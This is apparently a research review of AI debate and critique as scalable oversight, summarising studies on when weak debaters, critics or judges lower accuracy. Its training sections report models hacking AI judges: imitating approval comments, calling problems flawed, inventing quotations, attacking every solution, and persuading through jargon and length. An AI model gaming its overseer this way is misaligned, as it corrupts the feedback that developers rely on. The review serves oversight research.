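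The clearest recent drop in human judges' accuracy occurred among Jain and colleagues' practiced raters. Their accuracy fell when they saw a display resembling a critique with the critic's verdict attached, but not when they saw evidence alone. A weak critic might therefore do less harm if it pointed to something worth checking without giving a verdict. Elasky and colleagues' experiments did not test this, because the critic always indicated whether it agreed.

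## Is a judge who watches a weak debate worse off than one who decides alone?

In most debate experiments, researchers give one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, and both must argue. The judge therefore hears a case for a false answer on every question, even an easy one. By contrast, a critic that finds nothing wrong with an answer can report that, so the labeler has no false objection to resist. Debate leaves the judge worse off if the honest debater wins less often than the judge would have been right alone.

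### The debate game

In Irving and colleagues' proposed debate game, training rewards each debater only for winning the judge's verdict, so one can gain only at the other's expense. After training, a developer can ask the model for an answer without holding a debate, because training against an opponent should have taught it to give the answer it could best defend.

"AI safety via debate" uses the example of a question about where to go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare everything about the two places, because each debater raises only the objection most likely to succeed. If there were a better objection to Bali, Alice would have used it, so a short debate can stand in for all the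 arguments the two sides might have made.

That last step works only with strong debaters, as the mathematics makes clear. Let *H* be a judge who can carry out only short calculations, and let *q* be a claim. Alice makes a statement *x* in support of the claim, Bob makes a reply *y*, and *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) is true if the judge then sides with Alice. With best play on both sides, Alice wins exactly when

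∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*),

which means that some statement *x* holds up against every reply *y*. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". Irving and colleagues show that if longer questions can have longer debates, best play can settle any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes far longer than the judge has.

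"Every reply" means every reply Bob could make, but a weak Bob makes only those he thinks of. If he misses the one that refutes Alice's false claim, even a judge who reasons perfectly will accept it.

Small weaknesses add up in a long debate. In another of Irving and colleagues' examples, Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some large number. If her total is wrong, her count must also be wrong for the lower or the upper half of the range, and Bob says which. They split that half and repeat until a single number remains, which the judge can check. If Bob ever picks a half that Alice counted correctly, she can defend that count honestly and win. For numbers up to about a million, the debate takes 20 steps. If Bob picks the right half 95% of the time, he gets through all 20 without a mistake in only 36% of debates.

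Irving and colleagues hope that, if lying is harder than refuting a lie, both debaters will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can. They also worry that a debater may open with a falsehood the judge already believes, and that the honest reply may depend on premises the judge rejects.

"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate between AI players in one experiment, under nearly ideal conditions. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. An honest player and a liar both saw the whole digit, each claimed it was a particular number, and they took turns revealing pixels. The classifier was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels and 88.9% of the time after a debate. But the players tried out thousands of continuations before each move and could test them on the judge. The debate also reduced the judge's choice from ten digits to two.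 When the liar didn't have to commit to one digit, so that any wrong verdict counted as a win, the honest player won 74.4% of the time.

### Assigned sides and the pull towards 50%

In the original debate game, debaters choose their own answers, may choose the same one, and may admit ignorance. Experimenters assign sides because they need a liar to test whether honesty wins, and models trained to be truthful might otherwise agree. But a weak debater who is assigned a side can no longer admit ignorance.

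The break-even rule applies here, with *h*, how often the honest debater wins, in place of the helper's accuracy. If the judge sides with the more persuasive debater on a share *w* of questions, and alone would have been right on a share *p* of those, accuracy changes by

*w*(*h* − *p*).

If the two debaters are equally persuasive, *h* is 50%, and a judge who always follows whichever seems more persuasive is right only half the time, however accurate they would have been alone. The loss is 30 percentage points for a judge who would have been right 80% of the time, and falls to zero for one who would have been guessing.

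A weak honest debater can push *h* towards 50% by failing to find the decisive argument, and a weak judge can do the same by failing to recognize it. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* assumes the second effect in its mathematical model, where the chance of choosing the right debater falls to one half as the judge's ability falls to zero. A judge with no ability would also score 50% alone on a question with two answers, so debate couldn't make that judge worse. It could hurt a judge who knows enough to do better than chance alone but not enough to follow the debate.

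The same paper proves that when neither adviser is more capable than the judge, either some discussion format makes the judge worse or no format makes the judge better. A scheme that is never harmful and sometimes useful therefore needs at least one adviser more capable than the judge.

### When the judge hasn't read the text

Most early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read in full. Without a debate, such a judge is often close to guessing and so has little accuracy to lose. These studies could show that debate helps, but they were poorly suited to showing that it harms.

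Parrish and colleagues ran two such experiments in 2022, with people as both debaters and judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a reading test based on long texts. Each debater made one argument in the first experiment and had two turns in the second. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to Kenton and colleagues' summary, but there is no sign that either reduced it.

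*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used longer debates between skilled people, again about a text hidden from the judge. Judges did better after these debates than after consultancy, but debate lost that advantage when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters. This is one of the few comparisons of strong and weak debaters on the same task. However, it doesn't show that judges would have done better alone. The judges also began with no strong opinion on the questions, so they had no firm view for a bad debate to overturn.

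The largest gains came in 2024, when Khan and colleagues had strong AI models debate questions from the same reading test. AI judges were right 48% of the time alone and 76% after a debate, while human judges improved from 60% to 88%. The judges could see short quotations that a tool had checked against the text, so a debater could not make up evidence. When Khan and colleagues tried tasks without a hidden text and used the same AI model as debater and judge, debate did no better than direct judgment.

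Kenton and colleagues extended the hidden-text design to two more datasets, using AI judges, and debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B. But all of them, including Gemma, did best when they read the article themselves. Much of the benefit in such experiments therefore comes from giving the judge information that the experimenters had withheld, which is different from helping a judge who has all the facts but can't work out what follows from them.

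### When the judge has the facts but not the ability

Some of Kenton and colleagues' questions had no hidden article and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science. On these questions, Gemma 7B was less accurate after a debate than alone, and so was Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged debates between copies of itself. GPT-3.5 was significantly more accurate after a debate, and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant difference.

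The weakest and strongest judges probably lost accuracy for different reasons. Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the arguments. Gemini Pro 1.5 was already as capable as the debaters, so it had little to gain from them, but the argument for the wrong answer could still mislead it. Debate seems to need a judge between the two in ability, though one model at each end is weak evidence for this. Three rounds of debate gave about the same accuracy as one.

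Another possible explanation is that reading a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, because developers mostly train and select them for answering questions directly. If so, a judge's losses reflect its training more than debate itself. Kenton and colleagues suggest training AI judges on debates and comparing them with people.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* uses a harder test of 620 expert-level questions on which two leading models disagreed and one was right. The models defended their answers for five turns before a much weaker AI judge. On average, the judges picked the right answer 49.2% of the time after a debate, compared with 19.6% when they decided alone.

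This large gain may only reflect a narrower choice. The judges alone seem to have been choosing among all the options on a multiple-choice test, while those who watched a debate could tell that the answer was probably one of two. Tossing a coin between those two could score 50%, so the arguments themselves added nothing on average. Gemma-3-4B, the weaker of the two judges, scored between 41% and 52% in all six combinations of debaters and dataset. GPT-4o-mini did much better than a coin toss on some sets of questions, scoring up to 69%, but it scored only 33% and 35% on the hardest set. There it either followed the wrong debater more often than the right one or chose an answer that neither had defended.

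The debaters' replies to each other may even have lowered the judges' accuracy. The same judges averaged 57% when they read arguments the two models had written independently. A judge who always believed whichever model was better on each set of questions would have scored 64.6%.

### What weaker debaters do to the judge

These studies mostly weaken the judge and keep the debaters strong. Kenton and colleagues also varied the debaters, from Gemma 7B up to Gemini Pro 1.5, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the AI judge. Every model, even the weakest, was more persuasive when it argued for the right answer. Stronger debaters led to more accurate verdicts when they could read an article hidden from the judge. When there was no hidden article, the judge was about equally accurate whichever models debated.

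So truth kept some advantage even in weak debates, which is encouraging. But the judge's stable accuracy on questions without an article may only mean that it relied on its own knowledge and gave the debaters little weight (a small *w* in the rule). A judge that depended more on the debaters could lose more accuracy when they were weak.

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) describes a similar pattern on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test truthfulness. As AI models became more capable, they did better as judges but no better as debaters, because each debater faced an equally improved opponent. If this holds more widely, a judge may do no worse with two equally weak debaters than with two equally strong ones. However, a judge's score after a debate can rise with its ability and still be lower than the score it would get deciding alone.

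When weak debaters produce their own answers, both can be wrong. In their February 2026 experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found that AI judges in this situation tended to endorse whichever argument sounded plausible, and that reading the debate made them more likely to do so. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers did at least as well as those who read a debate or a consultancy. Some of these results come from the coding benchmark whose tests later turned out to be faulty, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

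Letting one debater choose its side makes debate more like real use. In Kenton and colleagues' "open debate", one model defends the answer it believes and the other must oppose it. AI judges did slightly worse than in open consultancy when the first model had chosen correctly, and much better when it had chosen wrongly. The opponent made the judges more skeptical, which lowers their accuracy with a good model but raises it with a bad one.

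How the two effects balance depends on how often the first model is right. If this share is *c*, and the judge's accuracy is *a* when the model is right and *b* when it is wrong, overall accuracy is

*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge in consultancy is right 90% of the time when the model is right and 15% of the time when it is wrong, while in open debate those rates are 80% and 45%. With a model that is right 84% of the time, the judge is right 78% of the time after consultancy and 74% after debate. With a model that is right 60% of the time, the judge's scores are 60% and 66%. Debate would then fail more gracefully as the model weakens, even though consultancy is better with the strong model. With the weaker model, though, a judge who is right 70% of the time alone would do better without either. A real test would also have to measure the judge's accuracy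 on right and wrong answers again for each model, since judges may more easily notice when a weaker model is wrong.

### People gained and the smallest judge collapsed

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct comparison of human and AI judges. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of at most 100 words. Each judge chose a statement before the debate and again afterwards, so the first choice shows how the same judge decides without a debate. The judges were 507 people, who each took part in one session, and eight AI models.

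The table shows results for judges who evaluated the statements that were actually debated. The AI judges received no instructions about what to believe beforehand.

| Judge | Alone | After debate | Change in points | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | +5.5 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | +3.0 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | No |
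| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | −1.5 | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | −6.3 | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | Yes |

Two other small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also became less accurate, though not significantly.

Gemma's result is a clear harmful failure, and close to what the 50% argument predicts. Alone, the model was right almost three quarters of the time, but after reading two skillful cases it did no better than chance. It scored about as badly in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution*, which used different debaters and questions.

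The judge may instead have been ignoring the arguments. The AI judges saw each debate in both orders, so a judge that always sided with the first speaker would also score exactly 50%. Kenton and colleagues found that AI judges often favor one position, and more so in debates than in other formats. In either case the judge stops using what it knew, but better debaters would not help a judge that responds only to the order of the speeches.

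Claude Sonnet 4's loss could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the model may be too close in ability to the debaters, as Gemini Pro 1.5 was in Kenton and colleagues' experiment. But GPT-5.2 is hardly further from the debaters in ability, and it improved.

### How much did people learn from the debates?

More people were right at the end than at the start. But they started below 50% because Carro and colleagues designed the study so that about half of the judges began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. Someone who believes this will usually choose the false statement about a more specific question too.

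A judge who starts below 50% can improve just by becoming uncertain. If everyone had replaced their first answer with a coin toss, accuracy would have risen from 41.3% to 50%, which is more than half of the observed gain. Gemma started at 72.3%, so the same change would have lowered its accuracy by 22 points. Part of the difference between people and small models therefore comes from their starting accuracy.

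The rest of the evidence suggests that people did learn something. In another group, accuracy rose from 52% to 63% after people watched the debate and before they discussed it together, though this gain was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. When Carro and colleagues combined this group with the main debate group, 61.3% were right after the debate. Debate also changed many more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. The honest debater therefore seems to have had a modest advantage with people.

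By the break-even rule, this edge is enough to help a person who would otherwise guess. It might not be enough for someone who would be right 70% of the time alone, unless that person could also tell when to ignore the debaters. People who were less confident in their first answer gained about four points more than confident ones, as one would hope, but the difference could easily be chance.

To test whether the lesson carried over, Carro and colleagues asked another group about a different statement on the same general topic. This group scored 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it. Its score after the debate is almost the same as the main group's, but the confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so it is not clearly better than guessing.

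Consultancy did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but it made them more confident. It lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Unlike the slightly smaller fall after a debate, this one was statistically significant. Having an opponent may have reduced the harm a little, but the model's final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and it was highest when the model answered alone.

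### A judge who already has the wrong belief

Averages can hide opposite effects on judges with different beliefs. Carro and colleagues instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false general belief about each topic, while remaining open to strong arguments. Across both groups, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy barely changed, from 52.3% to 50.8%. But accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among judges with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those with the false belief.

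Debate therefore pushed both groups further towards what they already believed. Because the sides are assigned, one debater always supplies a well-written argument for the judge's belief. After consultancy, both groups moved the other way. Judges with the true belief fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false belief rose from 11% to 21%. Half of the consultants argued against the judge's belief, and those judges heard nothing in its favor.

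Other models behaved differently. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1%, and its accuracy with the false belief from 3.5% to 20.2%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy also rose significantly, from 53.8% to 60.9%. GPT-5.2, the model that had gained most without instructions, barely changed overall, and its accuracy with the false belief fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. Carro and colleagues also tried several ways of giving the small open models a belief, and with each one the models lost 8 to 11 points on average after a debate.

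These experiments imperfectly test Irving and colleagues' worry about judges who already believe a falsehood. A model told both to argue from an assigned perspective and to change its mind for good reasons may have trouble following these conflicting instructions. It also probably learned the truth in training, whereas a mistaken person doesn't know it. The topics were also simple factual matters, and no outside experts checked the statements. The results give little idea of how debate would affect a person with a sincere false belief about a long piece of technical work.

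### Style can decide a close debate

A debater can gain an advantage without having better evidence. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 369 people. AI models debated who had committed the crime in a short detective story that the judges hadn't read. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a common bias by adding jargon, making them longer, using logical fallacies, or returning to information the judge had heard early on. The rewritten side accused the real culprit in some debates and an innocent suspect in others.

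The changes moved verdicts towards the altered side by 8.6 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. The estimates for the four techniques ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was significant on its own. Liu and colleagues kept only rewritten debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none the other way, so ordinary use of such language would probably have a smaller effect.

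An effect of this size matters if truth has only a modest advantage. In Carro and colleagues' study, people ended about 8 to 11 points above chance. If only the dishonest side had used these techniques, and the techniques had worked as well as they did in the detective stories, most of that margin would have disappeared. This comparison is rough because the two studies used very different questions. None of the techniques requires much knowledge of the subject, so a debater too weak to find a real argument could still use them.

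If the judge can check only a few of the debaters' claims, the results could be misleading. A dishonest debater can make true statements that have no bearing on the question, and a judge who checks one of these and finds it accurate may wrongly trust the rest of the case. To avoid this, the judge has to know which claims matter, and weak judges are likely to be bad at this too.

### Discussion among models is a different scheme

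Researchers also use "debate" for a procedure in which several models discuss a question and then answer it as a group. No model has to defend a false answer, and no separate judge hears the arguments. The models may change their answers during the discussion, so the main danger is that a model with a wrong answer will persuade the others.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this with small models that judged whether solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems were correct. Unlike the judges in most oversight experiments, these models could compare each solution with a reference answer. Three models gave separate verdicts, then criticized each other's reasoning and revised their own for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

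No group did better than its strongest member working alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.0%, compared with 87.8% for one copy. The best group of different models scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues think that a confident model with a wrong verdict can lead a correct one to change its verdict, because a simple "correct" or "incorrect" leaves little to discuss. The losses are small, and they are measured against the best member of each group, so a developer who didn't know which model was best might still prefer the group.

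Carro and colleagues observed the same pressure to conform when AI judges discussed a debate they had read. In groups of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the group had to reach agreement, its accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. In groups of seven judges drawn from different models, however, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. Discussion made almost no difference for human judges.

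*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution* combines the two procedures: the models try to agree, and then a weaker AI judge gives the verdict. The judge contributed almost nothing, accepting the models' answer in 605 of the 607 cases where they agreed. The procedure raised average accuracy to 62.1%, well above debate, but it gave no protection when the models agreed on a wrong answer. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 usually persuaded each other of the wrong answer, and the judges scored about 38%, compared with about 57% for judges who read the two models' arguments without any discussion between the models.

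## What happens when a weak judge's verdicts train the debaters?

Most experiments so far have not trained the debaters on the judge's verdicts. Doing so can turn a small weakness in the judge into a large one. Suppose a judge accepts any solution containing a certain phrase, even if it is wrong, and one solution in a thousand contains the phrase. At first this barely affects the judge's accuracy. But solutions with the phrase receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common, and eventually the judge approves almost everything.

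Kenton and colleagues (2026) note that convincing an AI judge is often easier than solving the task. Tricks for convincing the judge also carry over to new problems better than mathematical skills do. When they trained a model on only a fifth of their mathematics problems and rewarded it for matching the true answers, it did much better on the problems it had practiced than on new ones. When they used an AI judge's verdicts as the reward, the difference was much smaller. Their explanation is that a model may be able to exploit one weakness in a judge on every problem, while a mathematical skill helps with only some.

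The judge is an AI model in all the training experiments below, so the baseline is RLAIF, which is only a stand-in for plain human feedback. Human judges would probably fall for different tricks than AI judges do, but Kenton and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wen and colleagues in which models trained with RLHF learned to write convincing wrong answers.

### An early gain with small debaters

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. The debaters were copies of a small model, Llama3-8B, and argued about a story hidden from the judge. The judge was the more capable GPT-4 Turbo, which had already been trained on human verdicts. After the debaters practiced against themselves, the judge was right 4 percentage points more often than with debaters that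 had only imitated earlier transcripts. Training consultants the same way brought no gain.

The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as they had before training. They also persuaded a second judge, GPT-4o, about as well as the one they had trained against. The consultants' skill carried over much less, which suggests that they had learned what worked on one particular judge. But the debaters' replies to each other did not seem to matter, since the judge was just as accurate after debates with a single turn. As in other experiments with hidden texts, debate may have helped mainly by giving the judge evidence it lacked.

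### Debate slowed judge hacking

Kenton and colleagues removed that advantage in 2026 by using competition-style math problems that the judge could read in full. A single model played both the generator, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which looked for flaws in it. The fixed judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved about 67% of the held-out problems on its own. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

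The judge read the solution and the critique and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The generator's reward, *r*, was the share of votes in its favor, and the critic's was 1 − *r*. If six of the eight votes favored the generator, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Training then adjusted the model in both roles. The RLAIF baseline had no critic, and the generator received *r*. A third version rewarded the generator for matching the true answer, which shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect feedback.

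To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely a judge's verdicts follow the truth. It is 1 for a judge who is always right, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for a judge who is always wrong. If a judge accepts *a* right solutions and rejects *b* right ones, and accepts *c* wrong solutions and rejects *d* wrong ones, then

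MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right, and a judge accepts 65 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.47. After the generator learns to exploit the judge, the judge accepts 73 right solutions and 22 wrong ones. Accuracy drops only from 80% to 76%, but the MCC drops to 0.19 because the judge now accepts nearly everything. The generator's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95.

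Kenton and colleagues saw this pattern in the baseline, where reward rose while the MCC and then the generator's accuracy fell. With a critic, the MCC held steady for much longer. Accuracy on held-out problems peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with RLAIF and 77.3% with true answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the other two. Accuracy with debate also stayed near its peak, which matters more in practice because a developer without the true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training on the judge alone.

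The two-point gain is based on four debate runs and three baseline runs. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% chance that debate's peak was really higher, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. Debate training also used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each batch trained the generator, so some of the stability may come from slower training rather than the critic.

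In the baseline, without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, as if the solution had already passed. About 90% of its solutions included such comments by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. It also declared problems flawed and adopted an authoritative tone. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the generator still took shortcuts and occasionally called a problem flawed, but it didn't learn to imitate the judge or adopt an authoritative tone.

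Kenton and colleagues don't know exactly why the critic helped. It may have given the judge useful information, or it may only have stopped the generator from exploiting the judge's worst errors. A toy experiment, *Quantilized Debate and Consultancy in Image Environments 2*, supports the second explanation. Its judge was a small image classifier that was trained on randomly picked squares and saw only 4 of an image's 36 squares. An agent named what the picture showed and chose the squares that would best persuade the judge.

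As the agent became better at choosing squares, its share of correct answers fell by 3 to 23 percentage points, depending on the dataset. When an opponent chose half of the squares, accuracy ended between 4 points below and 2 points above what the judge could achieve by averaging its verdicts over random squares. So the opponent prevented most of the loss of accuracy but hardly improved on the unaided judge. Once the experimenters trained the judge on the games it had to decide, debate had no clear advantage over a single agent. But that training needs true answers, which are missing where oversight matters most.

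### A weaker judge needed a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues then weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The weakened judge could rarely solve a problem by itself, and without a critic, the generator hacked it sooner. A critique slowed the decline, and a critique followed by a rebuttal from the generator slowed it further. Held-out accuracy was also higher with a critique, and highest with both a critique and a rebuttal. With the rebuttal, the weakened judge trained a generator almost as accurate as the one the normal judge had trained with a critique alone.

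The transcripts suggest a reason. When the critic had the last word, it learned to bluff by making up quotations from the solution or claiming that the generator had misread the problem, and the weakened judge usually believed it. A rebuttal lets the generator point out that a quotation is false, which even a weak judge can check against the solution. After rebuttals, the judge focused more on the mathematics in its short replies. But the generator also learned to use bold type, capital letters and accusations against the critic in its rebuttals.

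The rebuttal brought no benefit with the normal judge. Elasky and colleagues also found that one critique gave nearly all of the benefit for single verdicts, but their critics had not been trained against the judge. A rebuttal may help little until the critic has learned to bluff.

By the definition used here, debate failed gracefully in this experiment, since training on the weakened judge's verdicts produced a better model with debate than without it. But Kenton and colleagues kept the debaters strong and weakened only the judge, so the result doesn't show what would happen if the critic were weak during training.

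### Critics learn to hack the judge too

The critic receives 1 − *r*, so it gains whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. In preliminary experiments without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments even when they were no better. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by penalizing critiques over a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated, but the generator's accuracy remained stable.

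They think that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless the developer restricts the players. But a critic restricted to 100 words may be unable to explain a subtle error. Instructions alone were not enough to prevent the problem. The usual prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and never to mislead the judge. The critic often conceded early in training, but later it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic whose prompt told it to attack.

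Wells and colleagues (2026) observed how an unrestrained critic affects a weak judge, in an experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. The debaters were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the judge was a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. The problems came from MATH, an older set of competition questions. The debaters could already solve most of them, so Wells and colleagues shortened the debaters' reasoning to leave room for improvement. In the longer version of the debate, the proposer wrote a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic spoke last.

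After about 50 training steps, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language. Sometimes it agreed with the solution in its first turn and attacked it in its last, when the proposer could no longer answer. Yet the proposer's accuracy on new problems kept rising and ended higher than that of a proposer trained on the judge's verdicts alone. These results come from a single run of each version.

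The order of speeches may explain why a longer debate helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge but did not protect Wells and colleagues' judge. In the Kenton debates, the third turn gave the generator the last word, while the extra turns in the Wells debates left it with the critic. The models and problems differed too, so this is only a guess. When Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, the debaters' own model, rejections of correct solutions still rose, but more gradually.

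### Worse verdicts, better answers

A judge can become less accurate while the model it trains becomes more accurate. This is possible because the usual training methods have a model attempt each problem several times and compare the reward for each attempt with the average. If the judge becomes harsher on every attempt by the same amount, the average falls, but the same attempts still do better.

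Let *u* be the share of right solutions that the judge accepts and *v* the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A right solution earns on average *u* − *v* more than a wrong one, and this difference is what pushes the model towards right answers. If a share *s* of all solutions are right, the judge's accuracy is

*su* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *v*).

The table shows, with invented numbers, how the two can separate.

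| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions (*s*) | 80% | 90% |
| Right solutions accepted (*u*) | 90% | 40% |
| Wrong solutions accepted (*v*) | 50% | 0% |
| Reward for being right (*u* − *v*) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Judge's accuracy | 82% | 46% |
| MCC | 0.42 | 0.25 |

The judge ends up less accurate than a coin toss, but the reward for being right has not changed. The MCC also drops, so a falling MCC alone does not prove that training has stopped working. The evidence was stronger in Kenton and colleagues' baseline, where the generator's accuracy also fell. However, if a judge is so harsh that it rejects everything, *u* and *v* are both zero and the generator learns nothing.

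Such a debate is worse than plain feedback if the developer relies on the judge's verdicts to decide which answers to trust. They would discard many correct answers, and could easily do better with the same judge and no critic. A developer who keeps only the trained proposer may still do better than with plain feedback, as Wells and colleagues did. It helps that the judge errs towards rejecting right answers, which does less harm in training than accepting wrong ones.

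Kenton and colleagues got a similar result when they told both players to mislead the weakened judge. The critic invented errors and the judge believed them, so the verdicts were less accurate than in an ordinary debate. But the generator soon ignored its instructions, and its peak accuracy was about the same. When one model plays both roles, as in these experiments, training that makes it better at mathematics also rewards it for writing dishonest criticism, and neither accuracy figure would show any harm this does.

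### Selection in place of training

Training runs are expensive and hard to interpret, so the research group Arcadia Alignment tried best-of-N selection instead in *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (2026). In this method, a model writes N answers and the experimenters keep the one the judge scores highest. The model doesn't change, but a larger N mimics stronger pressure to get high scores from the judge.

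For each question, the model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. The judge, usually the weaker model Qwen3.6-35B, gave the probability that a solution was right. If solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance that best-of-*n* selection picks the one at rank *k* out of 50 is

(*k*/50)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/50)ⁿ.

The judge's favorite has a 2% chance when *n* is 1 and an 18% chance when *n* is 10. The experimenters could apply the same selection to critiques, choosing those that lowered the judge's score most. With enough selection on both sides, the winning solution is the one that scores highest after its strongest critique.

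In one experiment, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was the main debater on 28 questions, chosen because it usually got them wrong. On ten programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's preference alone made them more convincing but less often correct. On visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the same selection raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. A weak judge can therefore be good enough for one kind of task and open to exploitation on another.

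Adding a critic removed the harm on the programming problems and improved accuracy on formal proofs in the language Lean. A rebuttal helped further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where letting the solver think longer was more useful than debate. A rebuttal therefore doesn't always help a weak judge, although it did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment.

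Selecting the most damaging critiques barely changed overall accuracy compared with using ordinary ones. Selection helped where a strong critic could work out a specific input that made the program fail. It hurt on one problem where the critic could not find such an input, so selection could only favor critiques that sounded more damaging.

Even when a judge reaches the right verdict, it may do so by believing a false calculation. One program was supposed to calculate how many random moves it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. For three points in a line, starting in the middle, the answer is 5, and the program gave 6. In a weak critique, the critic worked through this case and wrongly agreed with 6, which left the judge 59% confident in the program. In a strong critique, the critic wrongly gave the answer as 4 and declared the program wrong, and the judge's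 confidence dropped to zero. Arcadia Alignment presents this as a successful counterexample, but the same false calculation would have been just as convincing against a correct program.

### Does the critic need training?

Arcadia Alignment's results suggest that a developer can prompt a fixed critic and train only the generator. Kenton and colleagues concluded instead that the critic has to train alongside the generator, because fixed critics only matched the RLAIF baseline or did worse in their preliminary experiments.

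The amount of pressure on the generator may account for much of the difference. Best-of-N selection can pick a flawed solution that a fixed critic happens to miss, but the generator never learns from this. In a full training run, the generator can learn what the critic tends to miss and exploit it on every later problem. The critic then becomes a second fixed judge with its own weaknesses. Arcadia Alignment says that a trained critic might become useful once the pressure is strong enough for the generator to start exploiting the fixed one.

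The critics' relative strength could also matter. A critic that starts out better than the judge may fall behind as the generator improves, and Elasky and colleagues found that critics with no advantage over the judge didn't help even with single verdicts. Neither side has strong evidence, since Kenton and colleagues describe their fixed critics in one sentence, without figures, and Arcadia Alignment calls its own result inconclusive. Settling this would take training runs that differ only in whether the critic learns.

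Evidence from another scheme supports training the critic, but that scheme doesn't rely on a weak judge. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2026) found that trained critics were more effective than fixed ones at improving factual text and computer code. The critic names one likely error in an answer, and an external validator checks it, so a false accusation fails however persuasive it sounds. Without such a check, a developer has to choose between a fixed critic, whose blind spots the generator may learn to exploit, and a trained critic, which may learn to exploit the judge's blind spots.

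In Arcadia Alignment's follow-up analysis, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques had a large effect, while favoring the harshest critiques mostly had little effect. A developer might therefore get much of the benefit more cheaply by collecting several independent critiques of each answer, without rewarding any critic for winning.

### When nobody can find the flaw

A debate can fail even when both debaters are highly capable and know that an argument is wrong, because neither can find the error. Beth Barnes and colleagues described this "obfuscated arguments problem" in 2020, after it arose in debates between people about physics questions.

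*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from arithmetic. A computer can quickly show that the product of two large primes is not prime, but no one knows an efficient way to find its factors. A dishonest debater says that such a number is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and claims of each range that it contains no factor. One of these claims must be false. In ordinary debate, the honest side has to say which one, and that would require finding a factor.

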